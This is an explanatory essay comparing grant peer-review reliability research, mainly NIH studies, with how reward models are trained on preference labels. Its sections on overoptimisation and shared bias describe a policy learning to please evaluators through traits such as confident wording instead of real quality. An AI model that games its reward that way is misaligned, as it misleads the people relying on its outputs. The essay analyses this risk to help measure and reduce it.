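# What grant peer review research implies for training AI to predict evaluator approval

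## How grants are scored, how reward models are trained, and what the two have in common

In grant peer review, a research funder asks scientists to judge proposals before it decides which ones to fund. Guthrie, Ghiga and colleagues (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, estimate that more than 95% of academic medical research money is allocated this way. Because funders keep the scores, researchers have for decades been able to compare them with what the funded projects later produced.

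Developers of AI systems use a similar arrangement. People judge a language model's outputs, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the first model, called the policy, so that its outputs get high predicted scores. In both settings, evaluator approval is the score, ranking or choice an evaluator gives when judging a piece of work. The funder or developer ultimately wants downstream quality, which is how good the work proves to be once somebody carries it out, uses it or checks it. Whether a reward model trained on approval also predicts quality depends on how strongly the two are correlated, which grant researchers have tried to measure.

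### One application at the NIH

Much of the grant evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. An application goes first to a study section, a panel of outside scientists. According to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), at least three members write critiques and give a preliminary score for "overall impact" from 1 to 9, where 1 is best. Overall impact means the likelihood that the project will have a sustained, powerful influence on its field.

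In its training slides for reviewers, NIH (2025) poses three questions: should the project be done, can it be done well, and are the expertise and resources in place? The answer to the first, which concerns importance, limits how good an overall score a reviewer should give. Reviewers otherwise weigh the criteria as they see fit, and the overall score is not an average of the criterion scores, according to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, guidance from NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases. Two reviewers can therefore agree on every strength and weakness of an application and still give it different overall scores.

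If the three assigned reviewers enter scores of 2, 3 and 4, the average of 3 determines whether the panel discusses the application. Panels normally discuss the better-scoring half of applications. NIH cut that to about a third after a lapse in government funding in 2025 left it with a backlog, and NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) extends the cut to the January 2027 round. Applications in the middle third are now labeled "competitive but not discussed". They receive written critiques but no final score, and an institute may still fund them, according to NIH's *My Application Was Scored as “Competitive But Not Discussed” During Review* (2026).

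If the application reaches discussion, the assigned reviewers explain their scores and the rest of the panel asks questions. The aim, according to the slides, is "clarity, not consensus". Every member then votes privately, including those who wrote no critique. NIH averages the votes, rounds to one decimal place and multiplies by ten, so a mean of 2.74 becomes a score of 27.

NIH also computes a percentile for many applications. *Scoring and Summary Statements*, from the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS), defines it as an application's rank among those the same study section reviewed at its last three meetings. A lower percentile is better. Because applications are ranked only within their own study section, a panel that scores everyone harshly does not worsen its applicants' percentiles.

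In the last step, about half of the institutes used to set a payline, a percentile up to which they funded applications, with exceptions in both directions. NIH ended paylines from the January 2026 round (NIH, 2025), and staff now weigh the critiques together with institute priorities, career stage, geography and budget. Institute directors still make the final decision (NIH, 2026). Jon Lorsch, NIH's deputy director for extramural research, gave one reason for the change in an August webinar (NIH, 2026). An application that gets a 3 from all three reviewers and one that gets 1, 3 and 6 can both end up with a final score of 30, and under a strict payline they would be treated the same.

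The same month, NIH proposed to stop releasing final scores and percentiles and to report three broad categories instead, while still calculating the scores internally. The change was still a proposal in early November, when the Open Research Funders Group published its objections in *ORFG Responds to NIH RFI on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes*. The existing studies of NIH scores date from the older system.

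### One preference pair

Given a request to a chatbot, the policy writes two answers, A and B, and an evaluator reads both and picks, say, A. The two answers and the label recording that choice form a preference pair. The evaluator need not be human. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes preference data from trained annotators, other language models and mixtures of the two.

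Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual way to train on such pairs. Developers add a small final layer to a language model, which turns its internal state at the end of a text into a single number. Call that number r(A) for answer A. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons, converts two such numbers into a probability:

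P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, so a reward of 4.2 has meaning only in comparison with another reward.

Training compares these probabilities with what evaluators chose. The loss for one pair is

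loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's and the evaluator chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the evaluator chose B, it is 1.31. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the average loss. Each pair's effect on the gap between the two scores is proportional to the probability the model gave the option the evaluator rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

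If 100 evaluators judge this pair and 73 choose A, the average loss is lowest when the gap in reward equals log(73/27), or about 1. The gap therefore measures how lopsided the vote was. It would be the same whether A was slightly better in a way most people noticed or far better in a way about a quarter of them missed.

Developers lose some information before training starts, much as NIH does when it averages scores. Evaluators often rate answers on a scale, but developers usually keep only which answer the evaluator preferred. Meta added the size of the preference to the loss for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk. Evaluators may also rank several answers at once. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per request. Those pairs overlap heavily, and Lambert warns that a reward model overfits if developers shuffle them into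 the data as though they were separate judgments.

Once trained, the reward model scores answers in place of the evaluators. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. This cycle repeats without anyone reading the answers. Zhong and colleagues also describe reward models that select training data or pick the best of several finished answers, and methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Whichever method developers use, the policy moves toward what evaluators approved of. Overoptimisation occurs when developers keep raising the predicted score after progress toward the real goal has stopped.

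### What a score is made of

A study section's votes and a set of preference labels both come from people reacting to pieces of work, and the same simple model fits both:

score = quality + shared bias + the reviewer's own severity + remaining disagreement

Quality here means downstream quality, on the reviewers' scale. Shared bias occurs when most evaluators respond in the same way to something other than quality. *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior* (Lu and Kong, 2023) gives two possible examples from scientific peer review, the author's identity and the length of a proof. Severity is one reviewer's habit of scoring everything low or high. Remaining disagreement is whatever is particular to one reviewer's reading of one piece of work.

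The table applies this to invented scores for two proposals. Scores run from 1 to 10, and higher is better, unlike on NIH's scale. Proposal B is better, but proposal A is beautifully written, which raises the scores it gets from all four reviewers.

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** quality | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| shared bias | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
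| severity | −2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| remaining disagreement | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **score for A** | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 | **6.75** |
| **B:** quality | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| shared bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| severity | −2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| remaining disagreement | +2 | −1 | −1 | +2 | +0.5 |
| **score for B** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | **6.25** |

Differences in reviewers' severity move single scores by up to two points but the average by only a quarter of a point. Averaging also shrinks the remaining disagreement, but it does not reduce the two points of shared bias, so A wins. With a hundred reviewers of the same kind, the averages would settle near 7 and 6, so a bigger panel would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

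Preference pairs deal with severity in another way. Subtracting each reviewer's score for B from their score for A removes the severity term and leaves differences of 0, +1, +2 and −1. Two reviewers prefer A, one prefers B and one is indifferent. A reward model fitted to those choices would rank A higher, for the same bad reason as the panel.

Statisticians who fit such models to real scores usually use three terms. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) modelled each 2014 review score at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, as the sum of the paper's "objective quality", an offset for the reviewer's severity and a subjective remainder. The fitted variances, which measure how widely each term spreads around its average, were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Reviewer severity thus accounted for a small part of the spread in scores, and about half of the rest came from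 individual reviewers' opinions. Severity mattered more in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), which applied the same model to the scores people gave when grading the reviews themselves. The variance of the offsets there was more than 40% of the variance of quality, compared with 19% in the NeurIPS figures.

Cortes and Lawrence's "objective quality" is whatever the reviewers agree on. It contains the sum of the first two terms in the four-part model, and scores alone cannot separate them. One approach is to add other facts about the work. *Gender and other potential biases in peer review*, an analysis of 38,250 reports on grant applications, fitted separate terms for the reviewer, the applicant and the project, and included measured characteristics such as the applicant's gender and age. Such a model can show that scores vary with a characteristic, but it cannot by itself show whether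 that characteristic is also associated with better work. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, points out that reviewers who cannot observe quality may reasonably treat an author's record as evidence of it.

He also argues that specialists notice different features of the same proposal, so the disagreement in the last term can reflect real knowledge. "Remaining disagreement" is therefore a safer name for that term than "noise". If Reviewer 4 in the table is the only one who understands B's method, that lone 7 may be the most informative score there, and averaging dilutes it.

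### Agreement without accuracy

Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means the figures lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation.

Reliability is the extent to which a different evaluator, or a different group of them, would have scored the same works in the same way. Guthrie and colleagues put the test plainly: if review is reliable, different reviewers' judgments of the same proposal should correlate highly. For one evaluator's scores, and assuming that the four parts vary independently,

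single-rater reliability = (variance of quality + variance of shared bias) / total variance

The NeurIPS figures give 1.28 out of 2.79, or 0.46.

Predictive validity is how well a score given beforehand predicts downstream quality, and researchers usually express it as a correlation too. To measure it, they need a record of how the work turned out as well as the scores. For grants, that record mostly covers applications that scored well, because those are the ones agencies tend to fund. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, found that the funded applications had a narrow range of scores, a problem known as range restriction.

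A score can be reliable without being valid because shared bias is in the numerator of the reliability formula. Reviewers who scored every application by its page count would agree with one another perfectly. If quality and shared bias instead varied equally and independently, the average score from a very large panel would be almost perfectly reliable, since a second panel of that size would nearly reproduce it, but its correlation with quality would be only about 0.71, the square root of one half. A reward model that predicted the panel's average without error would have the same limit. High agreement among annotators is evidence that the last two terms of the score contribute little variation, but it can't establish how much of the remaining variation comes from quality and how much from shared bias.

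### Where the comparison is weak

Grant reviewers judge plans, while the people who label AI outputs mostly judge finished work, which they can sometimes check by running the code or comparing an answer with a known solution. Developers can also leave approval out and train on correctness. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from labels that mark each solution right or wrong. Being able to check the work should make approval of AI outputs more valid than approval of grant proposals, at least where checking is easy and evaluators do it. But Boudreau notes that journal reviewers have the completed paper and still do not replicate it. They judge its plausibility from indirect signs, much like an annotator who reads a long answer without testing it.

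The evaluators also differ. NIH recruits working scientists and forbids them to generate their critiques with AI. Annotators may know little about the subject of the answer they are judging, and some are language models. The effect on agreement is unclear. If specialists disagree partly because each notices something the others miss, less knowledgeable annotators who share written instructions might agree more but notice less. Reliability figures from one setting therefore can't be assumed to hold in the other.

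The two systems also use scores differently. Boudreau interprets 52 experiments as showing that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at finely ranking good work. NIH now treats the score as one consideration among several, but policy training has no equivalent of the programme officer who reads the critiques. When most of a policy's answers are already decent, the reward model has to rank decent answers, which is the task that peer review does less well.

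The largest difference is how often feedback arrives. NIH's advisory councils meet in three rounds a year, and the record round, in May 2026, covered 33,640 applications. A training run that scores 1,000 answers per step passes that number on its 34th step and reaches a million on its thousandth. Applicants do learn what reviewers reward. In the NIH webinar, Nora Volkow, who directs the National Institute on Drug Abuse, said that early-career scientists often score less well because "grantsmanship is learned over time". A policy learns in the same way, but it makes far more attempts and receives a score for each. A shared bias that tips a few decisions in a grant round could come to shape most of what a policy writes, so grant data probably understate the damage such a bias does when a system trains against it.

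## Measuring how far evaluators agree

Researchers can test how reliable review scores are by giving the same proposals to new reviewers and comparing the scores. Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon did this for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in a 1981 *Science* paper. They took 150 recent proposals, 25 funded and 25 rejected in each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, and sent them to new reviewers by mail, as NSF had done. For about a quarter of the proposals, the new ratings pointed to the opposite decision. They concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on the proposal and the applicant, and about half on which reviewers happened to be chosen.

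Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought that counting "reversals" overdramatised the results. A reversal was any proposal that landed in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other, so counting them only restated the correlations between the two rounds' average ratings. Those correlations were 0.60 in chemical dynamics, 0.66 in economics and 0.62 in solid-state physics. A reversal rate of 25% is about what moderately correlated ratings produce, which supports him. If ratings follow a bell curve, two rounds that correlate at r will put a share arccos(r)/π of the proposals in opposite halves of the two rankings. That share is 29% for r = 0.62 and 50% for ratings given at random.

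Those correlations describe averages of between three and four reviews, and averages agree better than single reviews do. To compare studies, it helps to convert everything to one review. Write V for the variance of what reviewers share, quality and shared bias together, and E for the variance of everything else in a single review. Single-rater reliability is then V/(V + E), and averaging shrinks only E:

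reliability of the average of n reviews = V / (V + E/n)

Working backwards from 0.62 and an average of 3.5 reviews gives a single-rater reliability of about 0.32.

### New reviewers for NIH applications

Two later experiments with NIH applications found much less agreement. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues had 43 reviewers rate and critique 25 applications under a close copy of NIH's procedure. They found no agreement on quality in either the scores or the written comments, and concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research proposed. Estimated single-rater reliability was exactly zero, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14.

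*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) describes the other, larger experiment. In it, 412 scientists, most of whom had served on an NIH panel, each reviewed three of 48 applications for the R01, NIH's standard research grant, so each application got about 26 reviews. With several scores from each reviewer and many for each application, the team could separate three sources of variation: consistent differences between applications, consistent differences between reviewers, and a remainder. The remainder was by far the largest, and the differences between applications were very small. The average of three reviewers' overall impact scores had a reliability of 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for a single review.

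Agreement also varied with the criterion. The average of three reviewers' scores for the investigator had a reliability of about 0.3, the highest of any criterion, while scores for the project's significance were among the least reliable. Forscher and colleagues suggest that reviewers may judge investigators by counting publications and past grants, which different people will count in much the same way. If so, reviewers agree most about the investigator because they use the same shortcut, which may not be a good guide to quality. Developers who choose annotation questions by how well annotators agree on them risk favoring questions that annotators answer with a similar shortcut.

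### Agreement after discussion

Both reliability estimates use scores that reviewers gave without hearing a panel discussion, but reviewers at an NIH meeting can change their scores. For *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) set up four panels of 8 to 12 experienced reviewers, 42 in all. The panels reviewed applications from one pool of 25 on cancer research. NIH had funded 16 of these at the first attempt. The other nine were the original versions of applications that it funded only after revision. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for less than that.

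Within panels, average alpha rose from 0.090 before the meeting to 0.665 for the final scores of all members. Between panels, it fell from 0.231 to −0.052. For the twelve applications that came up for discussion in more than one panel, the typical gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring panels grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points on the nine-point scale. One application received final scores of 20, 29 and 50 from three panels, while a fourth panel rated it too low to discuss.

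Part of the rise in agreement within panels came from the rules. Members who had written no critique were supposed to vote within the range of the three assigned reviewers' scores, or announce that they were going outside it. The recordings also show members working out together what a score meant. In one meeting, all three assigned reviewers announced a 4, the chair remarked that 4 was a very good score given the concerns they had raised, and all three changed their scores to 5. That panel gave the application a final score of 50, while another panel gave it a 30. Each panel had settled on its own standard, so agreement within one panel did not mean that another panel would agree.

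Pier and colleagues describe a Finnish experiment with a similar result. Its organisers randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that judged the same 65 applications, and discussion did not improve reliability. Annotation teams that hold calibration meetings can expect something similar. If everyone who labels the data attends the same meetings, high agreement may reflect a standard specific to that team, and only a second team trained separately can show whether others would apply the same standard.

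### Scores from funders' own files

Experiments need volunteers and permission to reuse old applications, so they stay small. Two studies from September 2026 used funders' records instead. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews written for four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024, and fixed most of their analysis before looking at the results. After exclusions, they had 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications, scored from 1 to 7. A single review had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder, which is close to the 0.19 to 0.23 that Guthrie and colleagues had gathered from older studies. The average score per application, based on three to five reviews, had a reliability between 0.50 and 0.65.

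*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) measured how far human evaluators agreed, as a benchmark for AI scorers, using 2,267 applications from four open UK calls in engineering, physical sciences and social sciences. The average rank correlation between two reviewers of the same application was 0.24, ranging from 0.19 to 0.30 across the calls. Members of the panels that later chose among the shortlisted applications agreed more closely on average, with a correlation of 0.38 between two members, ranging from 0.23 to 0.51.

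The panellists' figure is higher even though they scored a narrower set of applications, since weak ones had already dropped out. One possible reason is that panellists read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own. People who have just read the same three opinions will agree more than people who have not, whether or not they judge better. Thelwall and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which is that panellists score many applications and so use the scale more consistently. The data cannot separate these explanations. In annotation, labels therefore count as independent only if annotators chose them before seeing each other's answers or a model's suggested answer.

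Some studies report far better agreement, and the difference may come from what they measured. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found very high agreement among reviewers of applications for European Union research fellowships and related grants, even before the reviewers conferred. They used an index of how far scores lie from the average for the same application, which is also low when almost every application gets nearly the same score. They suggest that the generally high quality of the applications may have contributed to the agreement.

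For example, reviewers at the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, differed from an application's average score by only 0.54 points, the smallest gap of the four funders, but their single-rater reliability was also the lowest, at 0.18. Dam's scores covered the narrowest range, so small disagreements were enough to change how the applications ranked. A developer who needs to rank outputs should therefore look at reliability, since evaluators' scores can be close when they barely distinguish one output from another.

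### How a narrow range lowers reliability

Dam's figures illustrate range restriction, which may also explain much of the gap between the NIH experiments and the other studies. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 across all applications, each review adds error with a variance of 2, and reviewers share no bias. The reliability of one review is then 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33.

If only the top fifth of applications by true quality are kept, the remaining applications are closer together in quality. Assuming quality follows a bell curve, its variance within that group is about 0.22. The reviewers are no worse than before, so the error variance is still 2, and the reliability of a single review drops to 0.22/2.22, or about 0.10. The reliability of the average of three reviews drops from 0.60 to 0.25.

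Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) made this argument in *When zero may not be zero*, a reply to the zero reliability that Pier's group had reported. They used two sets of applications that included both strong and weak ones. One was a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications, scored before discussion, and the other was 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Single-rater reliability was 0.34 in the NIH sample (95% interval 0.31 to 0.37) and 0.37 in the smaller set. When they ranked applications by average score and kept only the best, the estimate fell, reaching exactly zero once they kept fewer than about 70%. In a short companion piece, *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, they ask researchers at least to label estimates from narrow samples "local".

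The table puts the main results on the scale of a single review.

| Study | Applications | Single-rater reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Cole, Cole and Simon | 150 at NSF, half of them funded | about 0.32 in physics |
| Pier and colleagues (2018) | 25 that NIH eventually funded | 0 (interval 0 to 0.14) |
| Forscher and colleagues | 48 that NIH eventually funded | about 0.08 |
| Erosheva and colleagues | 2,076 at NIH, full range | 0.34 |
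| Hesselberg and colleagues | 24,690 at four Norwegian funders | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Thelwall and colleagues | 2,267 in the UK | 0.24 (rank correlation) |

The two results near zero come from the two samples made up entirely of applications that NIH eventually funded. That fits the argument, but the 70% threshold overstates the effect of a narrow range alone. Erosheva's team used the same scores to choose the top applications and to estimate reliability among them. Choosing by average score narrows the spread of the averages but not reviewers' disagreements about each application, which pushes the estimate towards zero.

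In the invented example, suppose three reviewers score every application and the funder keeps the top fifth by average score. Those averages contain error, so the selection is imperfect and quality among the chosen applications still has a variance of about 0.53. New reviewers would score these applications with a reliability of about 0.21, but estimating reliability from the original three scores would give zero.

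Pier's reviewers were new to the applications, so reuse of scores does not explain their result. Erosheva and colleagues give another reason that does apply, which is that with few ratings per application, the usual statistical method often returns an estimate of exactly zero when the true value is small but positive. The interval of 0 to 0.14 includes 0.10, the reliability figure for selection by true quality, but not 0.21.

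The samples were also more varied than "eventually funded" suggests. In Forscher's experiment, half of the applications were the original versions that NIH had rejected. NIH panels had given these an average score of 3.9, against 1.9 for the funded half. The new reviewers still saw few consistent differences between applications. Range restriction probably explains much of the low agreement figures, but that doesn't show that reviewers can rank strong applications well.

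Other evidence suggests that reviewers agree mainly on which applications are weak. In Erosheva's data, the estimate stayed above zero longer in the lower half of the ranking than in the upper half. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, measured how often two reviewers put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding line. Pairs agreed on 81–82% of poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. But reviewers' scores were further apart on the poor applications. Two reviewers who give a weak proposal a 3 and a 4 differ by a full point, but both reject it. So whether reviewers appear to agree more about strong or weak applications depends partly on whether the researcher compares their scores or their funding decisions.

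### Random error and structured disagreement

All of these studies put into E whatever two reviewers do not share. That can include both random variation, as when a reviewer is tired, skims a page or hesitates between two scores, and structured disagreement, which would recur if the same people judged the work again. For example, a statistician may mark down a proposal for its small sample every time she reads it, while a clinician keeps rewarding it because patients badly need the treatment.

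Hesselberg and colleagues classify noise using the scheme in the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise is the severity term in the earlier model of a score. Pattern noise is a reviewer's particular response to one kind of application, and occasion noise is how that response would change if the reviewer read the application on another day. Pattern noise is structured and occasion noise is random, but they can't be told apart if each reviewer scores each application only once.

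Repeated ratings can separate pattern error from occasion error. In the earlier example, the quality variance is 1 and the error variance is 2. Suppose reviewers are equally severe, and 1.5 of the error variance is pattern and 0.5 is occasion. If a reviewer scores the same applications twice without remembering the first scores, the two sets will correlate at (1 + 1.5)/3, or 0.83. If the proportions are reversed, they will correlate at 0.50. Scores from two different reviewers correlate at 0.33 in both cases. The gap between reviewers' agreement with themselves and their agreement with each other therefore measures the pattern part.

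None of the large grant studies above has such repeats. Each reviewer in Forscher's study scored three applications, so its design can isolate severity, but the large remainder mixes pattern and occasion. The Norwegian data have the same limit. Hesselberg and colleagues found that severity mattered little, because removing every reviewer's leniency or strictness lowered average disagreement by only about 1.5%. The remaining disagreement could be random or structured.

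Some indirect signs that disagreement has structure come from how reviewers turn opinions into numbers. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that Pier's team found individual reviewers to be self-consistent but to differ from one another in how many weaknesses it took to lower a score. This is a rater effect, a lasting feature of how one person scores. It goes beyond severity because it concerns how steeply scores fall as weaknesses increase. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, found in an experiment with mock reviews that a proposal's risks affected scores more than its strengths did, and that reviewers varied in how they evaluated risk.

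Expertise may also be a source of disagreement. Hesselberg's team found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of a subject disagreed roughly 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Specialists may see methodological problems on which informed people differ. Funders may also send specialists the most complicated applications, which the study cannot rule out because reviewers were not assigned at random. Reviews that demanded more time and responsibility showed roughly 6% less disagreement, so effort and expertise seem to have opposite effects.

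How much disagreement between reviewers matters depends on what the scores are for. Harnad argued that some disagreement is informative and even essential to science, and that it may make peer review more valid while making it less reliable. Hesselberg and colleagues accept that disagreement can be useful but point out that it makes decisions unstable whatever its cause. An applicant is unlucky if a different draw of equally competent reviewers would have reversed the decision. Both positions can be right, because a funder can learn from disagreement in the reviews and still make unstable decisions when it reduces them to one number.

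A developer who trains a reward model on single labels reduces them in the same way. Random error in the labels mainly increases the amount of data needed, since the model can still learn the average tendency from enough pairs. More data does not remove structured disagreement. If 60% of annotators reliably want a short answer and 40% reliably want a thorough one, more labels make the model's estimate of that split more precise but do not show which users belong to which group.

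### Agreement in preference data

Developers usually report agreement as the percentage of pairs on which two annotators choose the same answer, which would be about 50% if both guessed. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI reported about 73% among the annotators who produced its training data and about 77% among a separate group who produced none.

The formula for reversals can also convert these percentages into correlations, which makes them comparable with the grant figures. If two annotators' impressions of the difference between two answers correlate at ρ, they choose the same answer in a fraction 1 − arccos(ρ)/π of pairs. Agreement of 73% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66, while the full-range NIH reliability of 0.34 would give agreement on only 61% of pairs. The conversion is rough because it assumes normal distributions and no ties, but the gap is large.

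The annotators' higher agreement doesn't show that they judge better than scientists. They compared finished answers side by side, under shared instructions. OpenAI had also screened applicants partly by how closely their rankings matched those of its own researchers. Selecting people who already agree raises reliability, even if what they share is a bias.

How ties are counted can change the agreement rate as much as a real difference between groups. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues collected human votes on answers from six models. Two people agreed on 63% of first-turn votes when ties counted as votes, and on 81% when the team dropped ties and inconsistent votes. The dropped votes were mostly on closely matched answers, so the higher rate comes from easier comparisons.

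Cleaning the data can have a more extreme effect. Suppose a developer collects five labels for each pair and keeps the three that agree best. If there are only two possible answers, at least three of the five labels must match, so the published data would show perfect agreement even if every annotator had chosen at random. Agreement is informative only if developers calculate it before they discard any labels.

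*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two preference datasets in which several people had labelled each pair of answers, and found that most disagreements did not fit the usual assumption in reward modelling that disagreement is noise. It sorted the causes into four broad classes: requests that left the task unclear, differences in the style of the answers, refusals, and annotation errors.

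A developer can test whether annotators' disagreement is systematic in two ways, without reading every disputed pair. The first is to show annotators some of their earlier pairs again after a few weeks, with the two answers in the opposite order, and compare how often they agree with themselves with how often they agree with each other. The second is to check for rater effects. An annotator's severity cancels out when they compare two answers, but a personal taste for brevity does not, so the developer can fit a separate weight on length for each annotator. If an annotator's past choices predict their new choices better than other annotators' labels do, at least some of the disagreement is systematic.

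### Pairs from one strong model

If both answers in a preference pair come from one capable model, they are likely to be close in quality, like two applications from the top fifth. The difference between two independently drawn answers has twice the quality variance of a single answer, and when one annotator judges both, it also has twice the error variance. The factors of two cancel, so reliability is again V/(V + E).

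V includes only the variation in quality among the model's own attempts at one request, because annotators compare two answers to the same request. It is therefore smaller than the variation across a whole dataset, where answers also differ in quality because some requests are harder than others. If V falls from 1 to 0.22 while E stays at 2, reliability drops from 0.33 to 0.10, as before, and expected agreement drops from 61% of pairs to 53%. A developer would need about 1,000 pairs with two labels each to distinguish 53% from the 50% expected by chance with the usual 95% confidence.

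Zheng's team found a similar pattern when an AI judge replaced one of the people. Agreement between GPT-4 and human voters rose from about 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the two models in a pair widened. Agreement measured on a mix of weak and strong models is therefore a poor guide to agreement on pairs of answers from a single strong model. A reward model has to compare pairs of this second kind when it scores one policy's answers to the same request.

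When answers span a narrower range of quality, shared bias can also make up more of the agreement that remains, because answers that are more alike in substance may still differ just as much in tone and length. Suppose that shared bias, perhaps a common liking for confident wording, contributes a variance of 0.2. Bias then makes up 17% of what annotators agree on when quality has a variance of 1, and 48% when quality has a variance of 0.22.

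The example assumes that annotators are no more careful with close pairs than with easy ones, which may be too pessimistic. Erosheva and colleagues note that the reviewers in their data scored against the full range of possible applications. People asked to compare only strong proposals might make finer distinctions, and the team mentions direct comparison as one way to help them. Preference labelling already uses direct comparison, so E may shrink along with V. Labelling a sample of same-model pairs twice, and reporting their agreement separately from that of mixed pairs, would test this.

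## Setting the number of evaluators and the ceiling on prediction

A single review of a grant application is a poor measurement, but the average of several can be a decent one. If r is single-rater reliability, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average:

reliability of the average of n reviews = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

This is the earlier formula, V / (V + E/n), rewritten in terms of r. It assumes that reviewers' errors are independent of one another.

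Take r = 0.24, the average correlation that Thelwall and colleagues found between two UK reviewers. Averaging three reviews gives a reliability of 0.72/1.48, or 0.49, and averaging ten gives 0.76. Solving for n gives the number of reviewers needed for a target reliability R:

n = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

A funder would need 13 reviewers (n = 12.7) to reach a reliability of 0.8. Going from one reviewer to three raises reliability by 0.25, while going from ten to thirteen adds less than 0.05.

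The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on r. Reaching 0.8 would take eight reviewers if r is 0.34, as in the full-range NIH sample, but 46 if it is 0.08, as implied by the larger NIH experiment. Forscher and colleagues, who ran that analysis, proposed 0.5 as a reasonable floor and estimated that overall impact scores would need 12 reviewers to reach it. Scores for a project's significance would need 17 if only the ranking mattered, and 21 if the level of the score mattered too. In their study of four Norwegian funders, Hesselberg and colleagues used a stricter target of 0.75. To meet it, the Norwegian Cancer Society would need eight reviewers per application, about twice as many as it had, and the Foundation Dam would need 14, about three times as many as it had.

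Published recommendations vary even more, because researchers set different goals. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that an NIH simulation found four reviewers to be ideal. Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, calculated that NIH would need substantially more than four to achieve the precision its scoring required. Snell (2015), in *Menage a Quoi?*, cites an estimate of up to 38,416 reviews per application. That is (1.96/0.01)², the number needed to estimate an average score to within 0.01 points with 95% confidence if individual scores have a standard deviation of 1. A funder that only wants to know which applications are better needs far less precision.

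Snell himself recommended five reviewers. He had nine independent scores for each of 100 Canadian fellowship applications, and drew from them at random to simulate panels of 1 to 21 reviewers. Beyond four or five reviewers, adding another made funding decisions little more consistent. But he built each larger panel by adding one score to the smaller one, so the panels he compared shared all but one score. At around five reviewers, adding one more changes few decisions, but replacing the whole panel could still change many. If two reviewers' scores correlated at r = 0.24, the average of four reviews would correlate at 0.95 with the average of those four plus a fifth, while the averages of two separate panels of five would correlate at only 0.61.

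In Snell's simulations, luck mattered most for applications ranked in the middle, and those close to the funding cutoff were most likely to have their outcomes reversed. That suggests adding reviews when the first few leave the decision in doubt. Similarly, an AI developer could collect two or three labels for every preference pair, then collect more for pairs where those labels disagree. The developer should calculate agreement statistics from only the first labels, because the extra ones all come from pairs that split the first labelers.

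### How well a perfect predictor could do

The number of reviewers also limits how well a model can appear to perform when developers test it against human scores. Suppose a model predicts the consensus exactly, where the consensus is the average that a very large number of reviewers would give. It has variance V. One reviewer's score is the consensus plus an independent deviation with variance E, so the covariance between the model and that reviewer is V, and their correlation is

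V / (√V × √(V + E)) = √r

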